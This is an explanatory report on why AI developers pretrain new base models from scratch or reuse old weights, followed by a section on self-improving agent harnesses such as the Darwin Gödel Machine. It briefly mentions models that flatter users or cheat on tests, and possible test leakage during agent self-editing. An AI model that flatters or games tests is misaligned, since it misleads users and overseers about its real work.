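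DeepSeek changed the architecture for V3.2 without training a new model from scratch. In a standard network each token attends to every earlier token, so the computation needed to process a text grows with the square of its length. DeepSeek's engineers added a small component, called an indexer, that scores the earlier tokens and keeps only the 2,048 most relevant. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains how they added it to a finished model. They first froze all the existing weights and trained the indexer alone on 2.1 billion tokens to match the model's existing attention pattern. Then they turned on the selection and trained the whole network on another 943.7 billion tokens. An experimental version scored about the same as its predecessor on standard tests and cost much less to run on long texts.

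Together, V3.1 and V3.2 added about 1.8 trillion training tokens, equal to 12% of V3's original pretraining. DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining.

V4 was almost certainly trained from scratch. Both V3 and V4 contain "experts", blocks of weights of which only a few are used for each token. V3 had 256 experts per typical layer, each 2,048 units wide, while the larger V4 model has 384, each 3,072 units wide, so most of V3's weights would not have fitted. The training schedule in *DeepSeek-V4* also looks like that of a new run. It began with sequences of only 4,000 tokens, gradually raised the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps, and used more than twice as many tokens as V3's.

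Even so, DeepSeek drew on what it had learned from V3 and reused most of that work apart from the weights. It kept V3's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with a few additions, built the new training data on the old, and changed the design of the experts only slightly.

On July 31, 2026, DeepSeek replaced the preview of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, with V4-Flash-0731. noze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the architecture stayed the same and only the post-training was new. The new post-training lifted the model past the larger V4-Pro on independent tests, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. The model's download page listed 304 billion weights, up from the 284 billion DeepSeek had given in April, which could have misled outsiders into thinking the model had been trained from scratch. noze thinks the new count probably includes an add-on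 for generating text faster.

V4.1-Flash arrived less than six weeks later. The documentation that AMAImedia reproduces describes a model trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, about 40% more than V4-Flash, even though the name suggests a small revision. The network has a new layout that uses 8 billion weights for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, and it was trained on both images and text from the start of pretraining.

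It is less clear how much of V4.1-Flash's improvement came from the restart. Before post-training, it beats V4-Flash on most tests but loses to V4-Pro on most. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, it scores 42.3 to V4-Pro's 55.2. After post-training, it beats V4-Pro on difficult agent tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, it scores 31.2 to V4-Pro's 12.4. According to the documentation, the post-training methods were standard and the important changes were in the data, especially large numbers of automatically generated tasks for agents.

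The October update then raised the Terminal-Bench score from 31.2 to 42.3. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, describes the update as minor, with only the weights changed. These figures suggest that the new base model mainly made V4.1-Flash cheaper to run for its level of skill, and that much of its skill at agent tasks came from later training. The new base model may have contributed more to that skill than the figures suggest, since tests of a base model do not measure how well it will respond to reinforcement learning.

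### Kimi K2 and its descendants

Continuing an old model can take about as much compute as starting a new one, as it did with Moonshot's Kimi models. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with about a trillion weights, 32 billion of which are active for each token, pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. For the next version, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot took a checkpoint from near the end of that pretraining and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. The engineers kept the language model's design and added a vision encoder, which converts images into a form the language model can process.

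Each of Moonshot's two pretraining runs took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token. The second run, for K2.5, started from the weights of the first. K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both count as continued pretraining, but K2.5 received about sixteen times as many new tokens.

Cursor then used Kimi K2.5 as the starting point for its own Composer 2. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. To check that the continued pretraining was worth the compute, Cursor's researchers tried it at three scales on a smaller Qwen model and found that the gains carried over into reinforcement learning. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 therefore contain much-altered versions of weights that Moonshot first trained in 2025.

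In July 2026, a year after K2, Moonshot announced K3, a larger model with 2.8 trillion weights, a new attention mechanism and about 2.5 times K2's "scaling efficiency", meaning how well the model turns compute into capability (Kimi, 2026). *Kimi K3* (2026) lists 104 billion active weights, more than three times as many as K2. These differences strongly suggest a new base model, but they don't quite prove it, because there are methods for growing a larger network from the weights of a smaller one.

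### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The three leading American developers publish far less about how they train their models, and much of what outsiders believe about them is inference.

Anthropic has put off the pretraining run for a new frontier base model until January 2027, according to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, which cites Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus. Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, therefore cannot be built on that base model. If the run takes months, the Claude models released in the first weeks of 2027 will also have to use older base models, unless Anthropic has another run under way.

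The training dates in METR's review do not show whether Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 share a base model, or when Anthropic last pretrained one.

The best-known claim about OpenAI is the judgment of an outside industry analyst, SemiAnalysis, that post-training alone produced 18 months of gains in the company's flagship models. If that is right, OpenAI released several of those models without a new base model that contributed much. This would be a stronger counterexample than any in the DeepSeek or Kimi families, because OpenAI was at the frontier at the time. OpenAI has not published a training history that would confirm the claim.

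Google stated in its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro that the model was not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, which implies a new base model. This doesn't show how often Google trains models from scratch, or whether it did so for the Gemini releases of 2026.

### Release intervals and base-model intervals

DeepSeek's Flash models show most clearly how often a company releases a model compared with how often it pretrains one. The guide to *DeepSeek-V4* dates the V4 preview to April 24, 2026. The next three Flash releases came on July 31, September 9 and October 17, an average of one about every two months, with the last two gaps under six weeks. The two base models in that period, V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash, came out four and a half months apart.

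| Developer | From | To | Interval between new base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | V4 | 16 months |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | 4.5 months |
| Moonshot | K2 | K3 | 12 months |

The 4.5-month figure comes from the smaller line of models. The larger V4.1-Pro was not yet out when V4.1-Flash was released. These intervals show how often a new base model reaches users, which matters for the loop because researchers can build on a model only once it exists, though the company's own staff may have it earlier. The intervals don't measure how long pretraining takes, because runs can overlap. DeepSeek may well have started pretraining V4.1-Flash before the V4 preview was public.

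Version numbers are a poor guide to whether a model was trained from scratch. DeepSeek's ".1" update in 2025 trained old weights on less than a trillion extra tokens, but its ".1" model in 2026 was trained from scratch. Moonshot's K2.5 took nearly as many new tokens as K2 itself, though its name suggests a smaller update. The base model behind a name can also change. After launching V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) temporarily redirected requests for V4-Flash to the new model, and from September 14 it did the same with requests for V4-Pro. Customers who requested V4-Pro by name then received answers from a separately pretrained model about a third the size.

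A large jump in test scores does not show that a model was trained from scratch either. The October update to V4.1-Flash added 11 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in five and a half weeks with the same architecture, while the new attention mechanism in V3.2 was designed to leave scores unchanged. Better evidence is a direct statement of which weights the training began from, or a change in the network's dimensions too large for the old weights to fit.

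DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore don't retrain a full model for each increment, and OpenAI and Anthropic probably don't either. V4-Pro, V4.1-Flash and K3 do each seem to have needed a new pretraining run, but they all have far more weights than the models they followed. Smaller steps, including one substantial change to the attention mechanism, did not need one. A laboratory that can pretrain a new base model only once a year can still make several real improvements in between. Keeping the old weights doesn't always save time, though. K2.5's 15 trillion tokens would have taken about as long to process on the same chips if Moonshot had started from random weights.

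## Why developers start again from random weights

Many developers pretrain a new base model from random weights even when they could keep training the old one, whose weights took months and a great deal of compute to produce. When compute and algorithms are improving quickly, old weights soon lose most of their value, so even a modest obstacle to reusing them can make starting again the better choice. Some of these obstacles are weaker than they sound.

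### What old weights are worth to a new run

Suppose a developer used one unit of compute to train its last model. The next run will use k units, and better algorithms now make each unit a times as effective. At the old efficiency the new run amounts to k × a units, while the old weights contain the results of only one. Even with perfect reuse, they supply at most this share of the new run's effective compute:

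1 / (k × a)

| | Fast growth | Small step |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute (k) | 5 | 1 |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency (a) | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Most that the old weights can supply | 8% | 83% |
| Length of a 100-day run with perfect reuse | 92 days | 17 days |

Both cases use illustrative numbers, but the fast one resembles a recent year at the frontier. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain in efficiency from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* uses a closely related measure. It divides the compute that training from scratch would have needed to reach the same performance by the compute actually used. Reuse helps if this ratio is above one. If the compute used includes only the new run, the ratio is at most 1.08 in the fast case and 1.83 in the other.

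Reusing existing weights therefore matters most when each new model is a small step from the last and compute has stopped growing. Laboratories are not in that position today, but they would be in a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

Moonshot's choices fit this pattern. Kimi K2.5's pretraining took about as much compute as K2's, so k was about 1, and Moonshot kept K2's weights. K3 was a much bigger step. If it trained on as many tokens as K2, the run used about 3.25 times K2's compute at 2.5 times the efficiency, and K2's weights could have supplied at most 12% of K3's training. K2.5's weights, which had two runs' worth of training, could have supplied about 24%.

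For a developer with less compute than whoever trained the old model, k is below one. A company that has a tenth of the original compute and no better algorithms may get ten times as much from the old weights as from its own training. It makes sense for a company like Cursor to build on Moonshot's weights even if Moonshot itself no longer does.

Saving 8% on frontier runs is still worth a lot of money, $40 million of the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024. But developers can save it only if the old weights fit the new model. A new architecture that is 10% more efficient would save slightly more than perfect reuse in the fast case. The low cost of giving up old weights explains why developers do it so readily, but they also need something to gain by it.

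### When the old weights do not fit

A weight is useful only in its own position in the network. If a layer gets wider, the old weights fill only part of it. Changing the tokenizer causes a similar problem. A model stores a list of numbers for each token, and a new tokenizer splits text into different tokens, so many of the old lists no longer match any token. Replacing the whole vocabulary does a lot of harm, though adding a few tokens does little.

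Developers can sometimes reuse a model's weights even when they change its design, as DeepSeek did when it added a new attention mechanism in V3.2. They can also enlarge a network, a technique called model growth. To make it wider, they add units so that the larger network at first gives exactly the same answers as the smaller one. To make it deeper, they copy layers. They then continue training the larger network, which starts with what the smaller one learned.

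Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, tested growth and continued pretraining in more than 450 training runs, with base models of 15 million to 1 billion weights. They found that one formula described the results well:

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

L is the model's final prediction error, D₁ is the number of tokens in the base model's original training, and D₂ is the number in the further training. E is the error that no amount of data removes, and the other letters are positive constants. A larger D₁ gives the model a lower error to start from, but it also weakens the effect of D₂, so a heavily trained base model improves more slowly with further training.

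In one test, Liew and Kato doubled a model from 0.5 billion to 1 billion weights by stacking a copy of its layers on top of the originals. After a little further training, the grown model beat a 1-billion-weight model trained from scratch on the same number of tokens, but the model trained from scratch overtook it when both were trained for much longer. The formula also predicts that a lightly trained base model will eventually overtake a heavily trained one. Liew and Kato tested this with a very small model, trained on up to about 2,000 tokens per weight, but results varied too much between runs to show whether it happened.

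Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Microsoft researchers, report a much more favourable result in *Beyond Sunk Costs*. They started with a mixture-of-experts model of 17 billion weights, trained on about 600 billion tokens. They doubled its layers and trained it on 300 billion more tokens, then doubled its experts to reach 70 billion weights and trained it on a final 100 billion tokens. It averaged 64.2% on a set of benchmarks, 6.2 points higher than a model trained from scratch (a relative gain of 10.6%).

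That comparison gives the new model only as much compute as the grown one used after the first 600 billion tokens, so it leaves out the compute used to train the 17-billion-weight model. This is fair for a developer that already has such a model, but not for one deciding how to use all its compute. Wang and colleagues also compared the two approaches at equal total compute, growing a 3-billion-weight model to 6 billion weights. Growth did about as well as a fresh start, or slightly better, unless they grew the model so late that little compute remained to train the larger one.

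The large test was also close to the best case for reuse. By the usual rule of thumb, the growth stages took roughly 1.5 times as much compute as the original training, and the algorithms did not change. The old weights could therefore supply up to about two thirds of the new run's effective compute, compared with 8% in the fast case above.

Wang and colleagues found that the longer they had trained the small model, the better the grown one did after a fixed amount of further training. Accuracy was 38.8% from random weights, 42.1% from a checkpoint at 8,000 steps and 48.5% from one at 96,000. This seems to contradict Liew and Kato, but both can be right, because a head start matters most when the further training is short. Liew and Kato also used a different method, stacking, which puts a copy of the first layer directly after the last. Wang and colleagues found that the size of the weights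 changes abruptly at that join, and they got better results by placing each copied layer next to its original. Stacking may explain some of the slowdown that Liew and Kato measured, but not all of it, since they also found a slowdown in continued pretraining, where the network keeps its shape.

Growing a small model into a larger one can help even a developer that starts from random weights. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a model with 560 billion weights and 28 layers. Meituan first trained a 14-layer version on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked two copies and continued training on about 20 trillion. It made the small version for this purpose rather than taking it from an older product, and that version received less than 1% of the training. In smaller experiments, grown models first got worse, then improved faster and ended up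 better than models that began at full size. Meituan also warns that training the small model for too long may make the large one learn less from each token.

*Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a longer chain, in which a model grew from 2 billion weights to 5 billion, then 9 billion, then 120 billion, with each stage starting from the previous stage's trained checkpoint. A model can therefore be grown sixtyfold, but that does not mean growing it is cheaper than training the largest model directly.

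### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

Engineers can also convert a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, into a mixture of experts, a process called upcycling. They copy one of the blocks in each layer several times to make the experts, and add a router, which chooses the experts for each token. The experts start out identical, so the converted model at first behaves just like the dense one, and they become useful only as training makes them different.

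*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) describes conflicting early results on upcycling. One group found that a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens, then converted to a mixture of experts and trained on another 0.4 trillion, was as good as a new mixture trained on 2.4 trillion. The dense training had therefore helped as much as the same amount of mixture training would have. Another group found that a new mixture caught up with an upcycled one after less training than the dense model had originally received.

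Liew and colleagues found that the answer depends on the amount of training. For a mixture of eight experts built from a 1-billion-weight model, the break-even point was about 4 billion tokens, when a new mixture matched a converted one that had received 4 billion tokens before the conversion and another 4 billion after it. Beyond that point, the new mixture did better. The researchers suggest that experts copied from a well-trained model are already close to a good solution, which makes it hard for them to specialise.

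According to their fitted constants, each doubling of the training data removes about 10.6% of the error that more data can remove in a new mixture. In a converted one, a doubling removes about 4.6% if the dense model had trained on a billion tokens, and about 4.3% if it had trained on a trillion. The converted model's head start therefore has to make up for improvement that is less than half as fast.

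These experiments used at most a few hundred billion tokens and 7 billion weights, so the 4-billion figure may not apply directly to a frontier model. But frontier runs now use tens of trillions of tokens, and the break-even point fell as models got larger, so a laboratory with a large budget would need a good reason to convert an old dense model.

If a developer cannot reuse the old model's weights, it can still distil the old model into the new one, whatever the architecture. Epoch AI calls this kickstarting and notes that it is more wasteful than enlarging the old model, because the new model has to relearn everything the old one knew.

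### Learning rates and forgetting

Even when the architecture stays the same, the learning rate complicates resuming training. This rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually raise it quickly at the start, then lower it gradually to about a tenth of its peak so that the model settles. A finished model that resumes training at the low rate learns new material slowly. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) studied the natural remedy of raising the rate again, or "re-warming" the model.

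Raising the learning rate also worsens catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on new data can ruin its performance on the old. This happens because the same weights hold old and new knowledge, and a training step on new data does nothing to preserve what the model already knew. The standard defence is replay, in which developers mix some of the old data into the new.

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) tested the two remedies together. They trained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, then on 200 billion tokens of German, raising the learning rate and lowering it again during the German training. With replay, old text replaced some of the German, so the total stayed the same. They compared the resulting error with that of a model trained from random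 weights on all 500 billion tokens.

| Training | Error on the old data | Error on German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| Continued, 5% replay | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| Continued, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Continued, 50% replay | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| From random weights on everything | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

When a quarter of the data was replayed, the continued model matched the retrained one on average and used 40% of the compute, not counting the original training. When the new data was also English, replaying 5% brought the continued model within 0.02 of the fully retrained one with half the compute. A model with 10 billion weights gave a similar result in that easier case.

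With the same algorithms, reusing weights trained on 300 billion tokens can save at most 60% of the compute needed to train on 500 billion from scratch, and it saved about that much here. Forgetting and a lowered learning rate are therefore not good reasons to start again, at least for models of this size, if the developer still has the old data and wants to keep the same architecture.

This has also held in practice at larger scale. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a DeepSeek coding model that started from an earlier checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2, saved before the learning rate had come down. It was trained on 6 trillion more tokens with 30% replay. The model became much better at code and kept most of its general language ability.

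In Liew and Kato's 2025 experiments, heavily trained models still improved more slowly, both with replay and when training started from a checkpoint with a high learning rate. Matching a full retraining once therefore does not show that a developer can keep doing so with the same weights for years.

Replay is also impossible for a company that builds on someone else's weights without the original data. *TFGN* (2026) proposes a method for this situation. One version adds new trainable parts to an existing model and, after an initial phase, freezes the original weights so that later training cannot overwrite them. The tests used a billion tokens in each phase, far fewer than the trillions in a typical update of a large model.

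### Whether a network can train for too long

Besides forgetting what it has learned, a network can become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. A related problem first drew wide attention in image classifiers. Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams showed that a network given a "warm start", meaning it was trained on part of a dataset and then on all of it, often did worse on new images than one trained on all of it from random weights. If this problem were severe in language models, developers would have to start again from time to time, even if reusing old weights took little computing.

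Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), from the AI company Zyphra, report the most direct test on language models in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens for each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its error fell and discarded the copy. The main training never included Vietnamese, so the language was new to the model in every test.

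Training on other languages initially made the models better at learning Vietnamese, but further training made them worse. The smallest models began to decline after the first cycle, while one with 83 million weights began to decline only after the seventh. The effects were small. The largest model's score on the Vietnamese test improved by a little over 1.5% before the decline began. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on a mix of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language cannot be the only cause.

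Larger models can train for longer before the decline sets in, but the gain is less than proportional. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate that it begins after

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of weights. That comes to about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Earlier work fits both figures: it found that models with a billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, and it found no consistent sign of this at 2 trillion in models with 7 billion.

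For a model with 32 billion weights, the size of the larger Olmo 3, the formula gives about 32 trillion tokens, roughly six times the 5.5 trillion that Olmo 3 trained on. The exact figure is unreliable because the model is a hundred times larger than any in the experiment, but the estimate suggests that a large model could go through several updates before its plasticity started to decline.

A more recent paper, *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), found the opposite of plasticity loss. Researchers trained checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on a reasoning task that required looking further and further ahead. The checkpoint from training step 100,000 learned to look 24 steps ahead with about a ninth of the compute needed by the one from training step 1,000. Even the earlier checkpoint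 learned to look 8 steps ahead with about an eighth of the compute needed from random weights.

The two findings are compatible. Pythia had been trained on only about 200 billion tokens by step 100,000, far below the 1.8 trillion at which the Zyphra formula predicts loss of plasticity for a model of about that size. Pretraining seems to improve a network's ability to learn for a long time before reducing it. For now, loss of plasticity is a plausible reason to retire very old weights, but it doesn't explain well why developers would start again every year. Engineers may also be able to delay it, for example by resetting inactive units or adding noise to the weights, though nobody has shown that this works for large language models over long training.

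### Removing data and learned behaviour

A developer may want to remove something a model has learned, such as a copyrighted book, private information, instructions for making a weapon or the answers to a benchmark. The effect of any one document is spread across billions of weights and mixed with the effects of other documents, so there is no separate record to delete. The developer can instead leave the document out of a new pretraining run.

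Training on other material does not reliably remove what a model knows. In the German experiment without replay, the continued model became much worse at English after 200 billion tokens of German, but it kept some of what it had learned: its English error was 3.56, compared with 3.97 for a model trained only on German. Knowledge can also come back after targeted removal. Lo and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) that when they removed the units associated with a concept and trained the network further, it soon recovered the concept using other units.

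This is a good reason to start again when the unwanted material entered during pretraining and the developer needs to be sure it is gone. It is a much weaker reason when the model picked up a problem behaviour in post-training, such as flattering users or cheating on tests, because the developer can go back to the base model and redo only the later stages, as DeepSeek did for V3.1. If the material entered late in pretraining, an earlier checkpoint may also be clean. Developers can also block some requests with filters around the model, which is often good enough even though the knowledge stays in the model.

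### Testing and serving one fixed model

A safety test applies to a particular set of weights. If the weights change every day, last week's result may no longer hold, and engineers who find a fault may struggle to tell which change caused it. A reader commenting on Transformer's article about continual learning made this point, noting that developers can audit and reset a model whose weights stay the same.

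A fixed model is also cheaper to run because the server can load one set of weights and use it for many people's requests at once. In the AMD test of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, handling 64 requests together gave about 15 times the output of handling one. If every user had a separately trained model, the server would lose most of that advantage, unless the differences between the models were small enough to store and apply separately.

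Both arguments favour releasing models in fixed versions, but neither requires a version to start from random weights. A developer can continue training an old model for a month, freeze the result, test it and release it. The need for testing may even be a reason to continue training, because a new base model can differ from the old one in every respect, and engineers may have to solve the same problems again in post-training.

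Testing could still encourage fresh starts indirectly. If every release needs weeks of evaluation, a developer has reason to save up improvements and release them together. By then it has more compute and better algorithms, so reusing the old weights would save a smaller share of the new training run.

### What laboratories have said about their reasons

Laboratories have said little in public about why they start again, and what they have said mostly concerns new research. CoRecursive, a programming podcast, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing a model called Spud as "a new base, a new pre-train" that brought together perhaps two years of research. OpenAI may have started again because it had collected improvements that it could not easily add to its existing weights, but Brockman did not say that the old weights were unusable.

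Meituan explains in its LongCat report that it grew its model from a new, briefly trained small one because this worked better in its experiments than starting at full size. It also explains why it did not train the small model for too long. For DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's K3, outsiders can only infer a reason from the models' changed dimensions.

The other explanations are mostly inference. The cost calculation uses public estimates of growth in compute and efficiency, not any laboratory's accounts. The evidence on plasticity comes from models far smaller than frontier models. The arguments about removing data and testing fixed versions are reasonable, but it is hard to find a laboratory that has given either as its reason for a particular pretraining run.

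If developers start again from random weights mainly because of cost, they should reuse more of their old weights as growth in compute slows. But if long training makes networks less able to learn, developers will have to keep starting again even if their stock of chips stops growing.

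## Self-improvement by changing the software around a fixed model

An AI agent can improve by rewriting its harness, the software around its model, while the model's weights stay the same. Each new harness may help it make the next edit. Researchers have built several such systems since 2025. The agents do improve, but much of the reported gain comes from extra computing or from quirks in the benchmarks, and the unchanged model limits any further improvement.

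### The Gödel machine

In *Goedel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. The program starts with a set of axioms that formally describe its code, its surroundings and its goal. It looks for a mathematical proof that a particular rewrite would serve the goal better than continuing to search, and makes the rewrite only once it has the proof. Because the proof must show that the rewrite is better than waiting for another one, Schmidhuber could show that every rewrite the program makes is optimal, given what its axioms can prove. Some useful rewrites may have no proof, and the program would never make them.

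Nobody can produce such proofs for an agent that runs on a language model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that even a tool for running tests, which seems bound to help a coding agent, may confuse it in some setups. They kept the self-rewriting but replaced the proof with an experiment, in which the changed agent is scored on a benchmark. This is practical but much weaker than a proof, because a score covers only the tasks in the benchmark, not every case that the axioms describe.

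### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system keeps an archive of agents, which started with one. That agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one that could view or overwrite only whole files.

Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

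where α is the share of benchmark tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four children, its weight falls to 0.1. An agent that solves only 20% and has no children gets about 0.05, so the search still returns to weak agents now and then.

OpenAI's o1 model then reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. On SWE-bench, o1 also received the hidden tests for the failed task, which could have let answers leak into the new code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

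The child then attempts 10 test tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents on SWE-bench get a further 140. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Only 51% of the children met these conditions. Keeping the weaker ones helped, because scores dropped twice along the line that led to the best agent.

Most of the useful edits were ones a human engineer might make. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a piece of text without rewriting everything around it. They also began to try again when an attempt changed only test files. Later, they made several attempts and had a model choose the best.

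### Results, costs and control conditions

SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects. Over 80 rounds, the share solved by the best agent rose from 20% to 50%. A leading open-source agent that people had built around the same model solved 51% of the same problems.

On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Choosing the best of many agents on 50 tasks favours those that scored well by luck, which probably explains much of the difference.

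The control conditions help show where the gains came from.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23% | 14% |

In a control run, the starting agent made every edit, so the editor never improved. The score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is the best estimate of what self-improvement added, but it may be too high, because a full run cost about $22,000 and the control about $10,000. However, Zhang and colleagues report that the control's progress soon tapered off, so more money might not have helped it much.

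A full run took about two weeks, or roughly one new agent every four hours. Testing the agents cost more than writing the edits. Each test on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so if about 41 of the 80 child agents were tested on all 60, those tests alone cost over $14,000.

The best agents also worked with other models, but the benefit varied widely. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% in the original harness and 59.5% in the evolved one, and o3-mini went from 23% to 33%. On Polyglot, where the search had used o3-mini, the evolved harness raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Switching from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the crude original harness raised the Polyglot score more than all 80 rounds of the search did.

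### Whether the improver improves

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it found improvements. People had written the instructions for what o1 should look for, and these were about coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program, all of which the agent can edit.

They tested whether the second part, the improver, got better. First they let agents evolve on two tasks, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and writing reward functions for a simulated robot. Then they froze the improver from the evolved agents and gave it 50 rounds to improve an agent at a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The median score stayed at zero with the original improver but reached 0.62 with the evolved one. Transferring only the part that did the earlier tasks gave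 0.10, so nearly all the benefit came from the improver. During the earlier runs, it had built a record of past scores and a memory of what had and hadn't worked.

This is good evidence that a procedure for making improvements can itself improve, and that the skill carries over to another field. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the starting agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. Part of the rise from 0 to 0.62 therefore came from learning that format.

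The evidence for compounding is much weaker. When Zhang and colleagues let the improver keep editing itself for 200 rounds, agents that began with the evolved improver reached 0.64 and agents that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience seems to have given agents a head start more than a higher final score. The 0.64 is also barely above what a frozen improver reached in 50 rounds, although the two set-ups differ. Starting from a good human-built grader, the system raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. The rules for choosing parents and scoring agents also stayed fixed in the main experiments.

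In other successors, researchers changed the procedure by hand. The earlier system based each edit on one failed attempt at a task. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), an agent can instead study its attempts at several tasks, or an attempt by an agent from another line, before making an edit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides the search by the results of all of an agent's descendants, because an agent that scores well may still be poor at producing better agents.

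### Sakana AI's case for less compute

Sakana AI, a Japanese company whose researchers helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, has a research programme on self-improvement. Its RSI Lab works with Schmidhuber, now the company's chief scientific advisor. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* argues that because evolution produced human intelligence under tight limits on resources, a laboratory with few chips should build systems that adapt and improve themselves and leave brute-force scaling to others. According to The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race*, the company plans to start with models built for agent work, move on to automated research, and then have agents write and test code for their own underlying architectures. Its long-term aim is wide access to frontier AI on moderate compute.

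A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost $22,000, less than 1% of the $2.75 million it cost to train the larger Olmo 3 model, which is small by frontier standards. But the run used two rented models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which other companies had already paid to train. Editing the harness lets a small company get more out of a frontier model, but somebody still has to train that model. The better agents also tended to cost more per task than the starting agent.

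Sakana's third phase goes beyond the harness to the model's architecture, and training a model with a new architecture again requires compute. The Decoder calls the approach plausible but notes there is no proof yet that it can offset the advantage of large data centres.

### Ord's ceiling argument

An agent that keeps redesigning its own harness might improve somewhat, but the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), thinks it very unlikely to take off while the model inside is fixed. AI development contains many feedback loops. Some take decades, such as finding a new way to make chips, some take months, such as improving pretraining, and some take only seconds, such as improving a harness. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of gains quickly if everything else stays the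 same.

Ord gives no data for this judgment. One counterargument is that code can hold knowledge that the weights lack. An agent can keep the useful tools it writes, and a large enough library of them might let a fixed model do things it could never do unaided. In principle the agent could also write a program that trains a new model, though the model would then no longer be fixed. It is unclear how much a fixed model can add before it can no longer tell good additions from bad ones.

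Confirming that an edit helped gets harder as progress slows, because smaller gains take larger tests to detect. If an agent solves about half its tasks, its score has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points on a 60-task test and 3.5 points on a 200-task test. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many tasks. An edit may take seconds, but a tested improvement took hours in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and later, smaller improvements would need longer tests.

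Some experiments do show progress levelling off. In *MemoHarness* (2026), the score on Terminal-Bench peaked at the fourth round of the search, and the score on a programming test reached 100% at the third. The second result is little evidence for or against Ord's ceiling, because the score could not have risen further even if the harness had kept improving.

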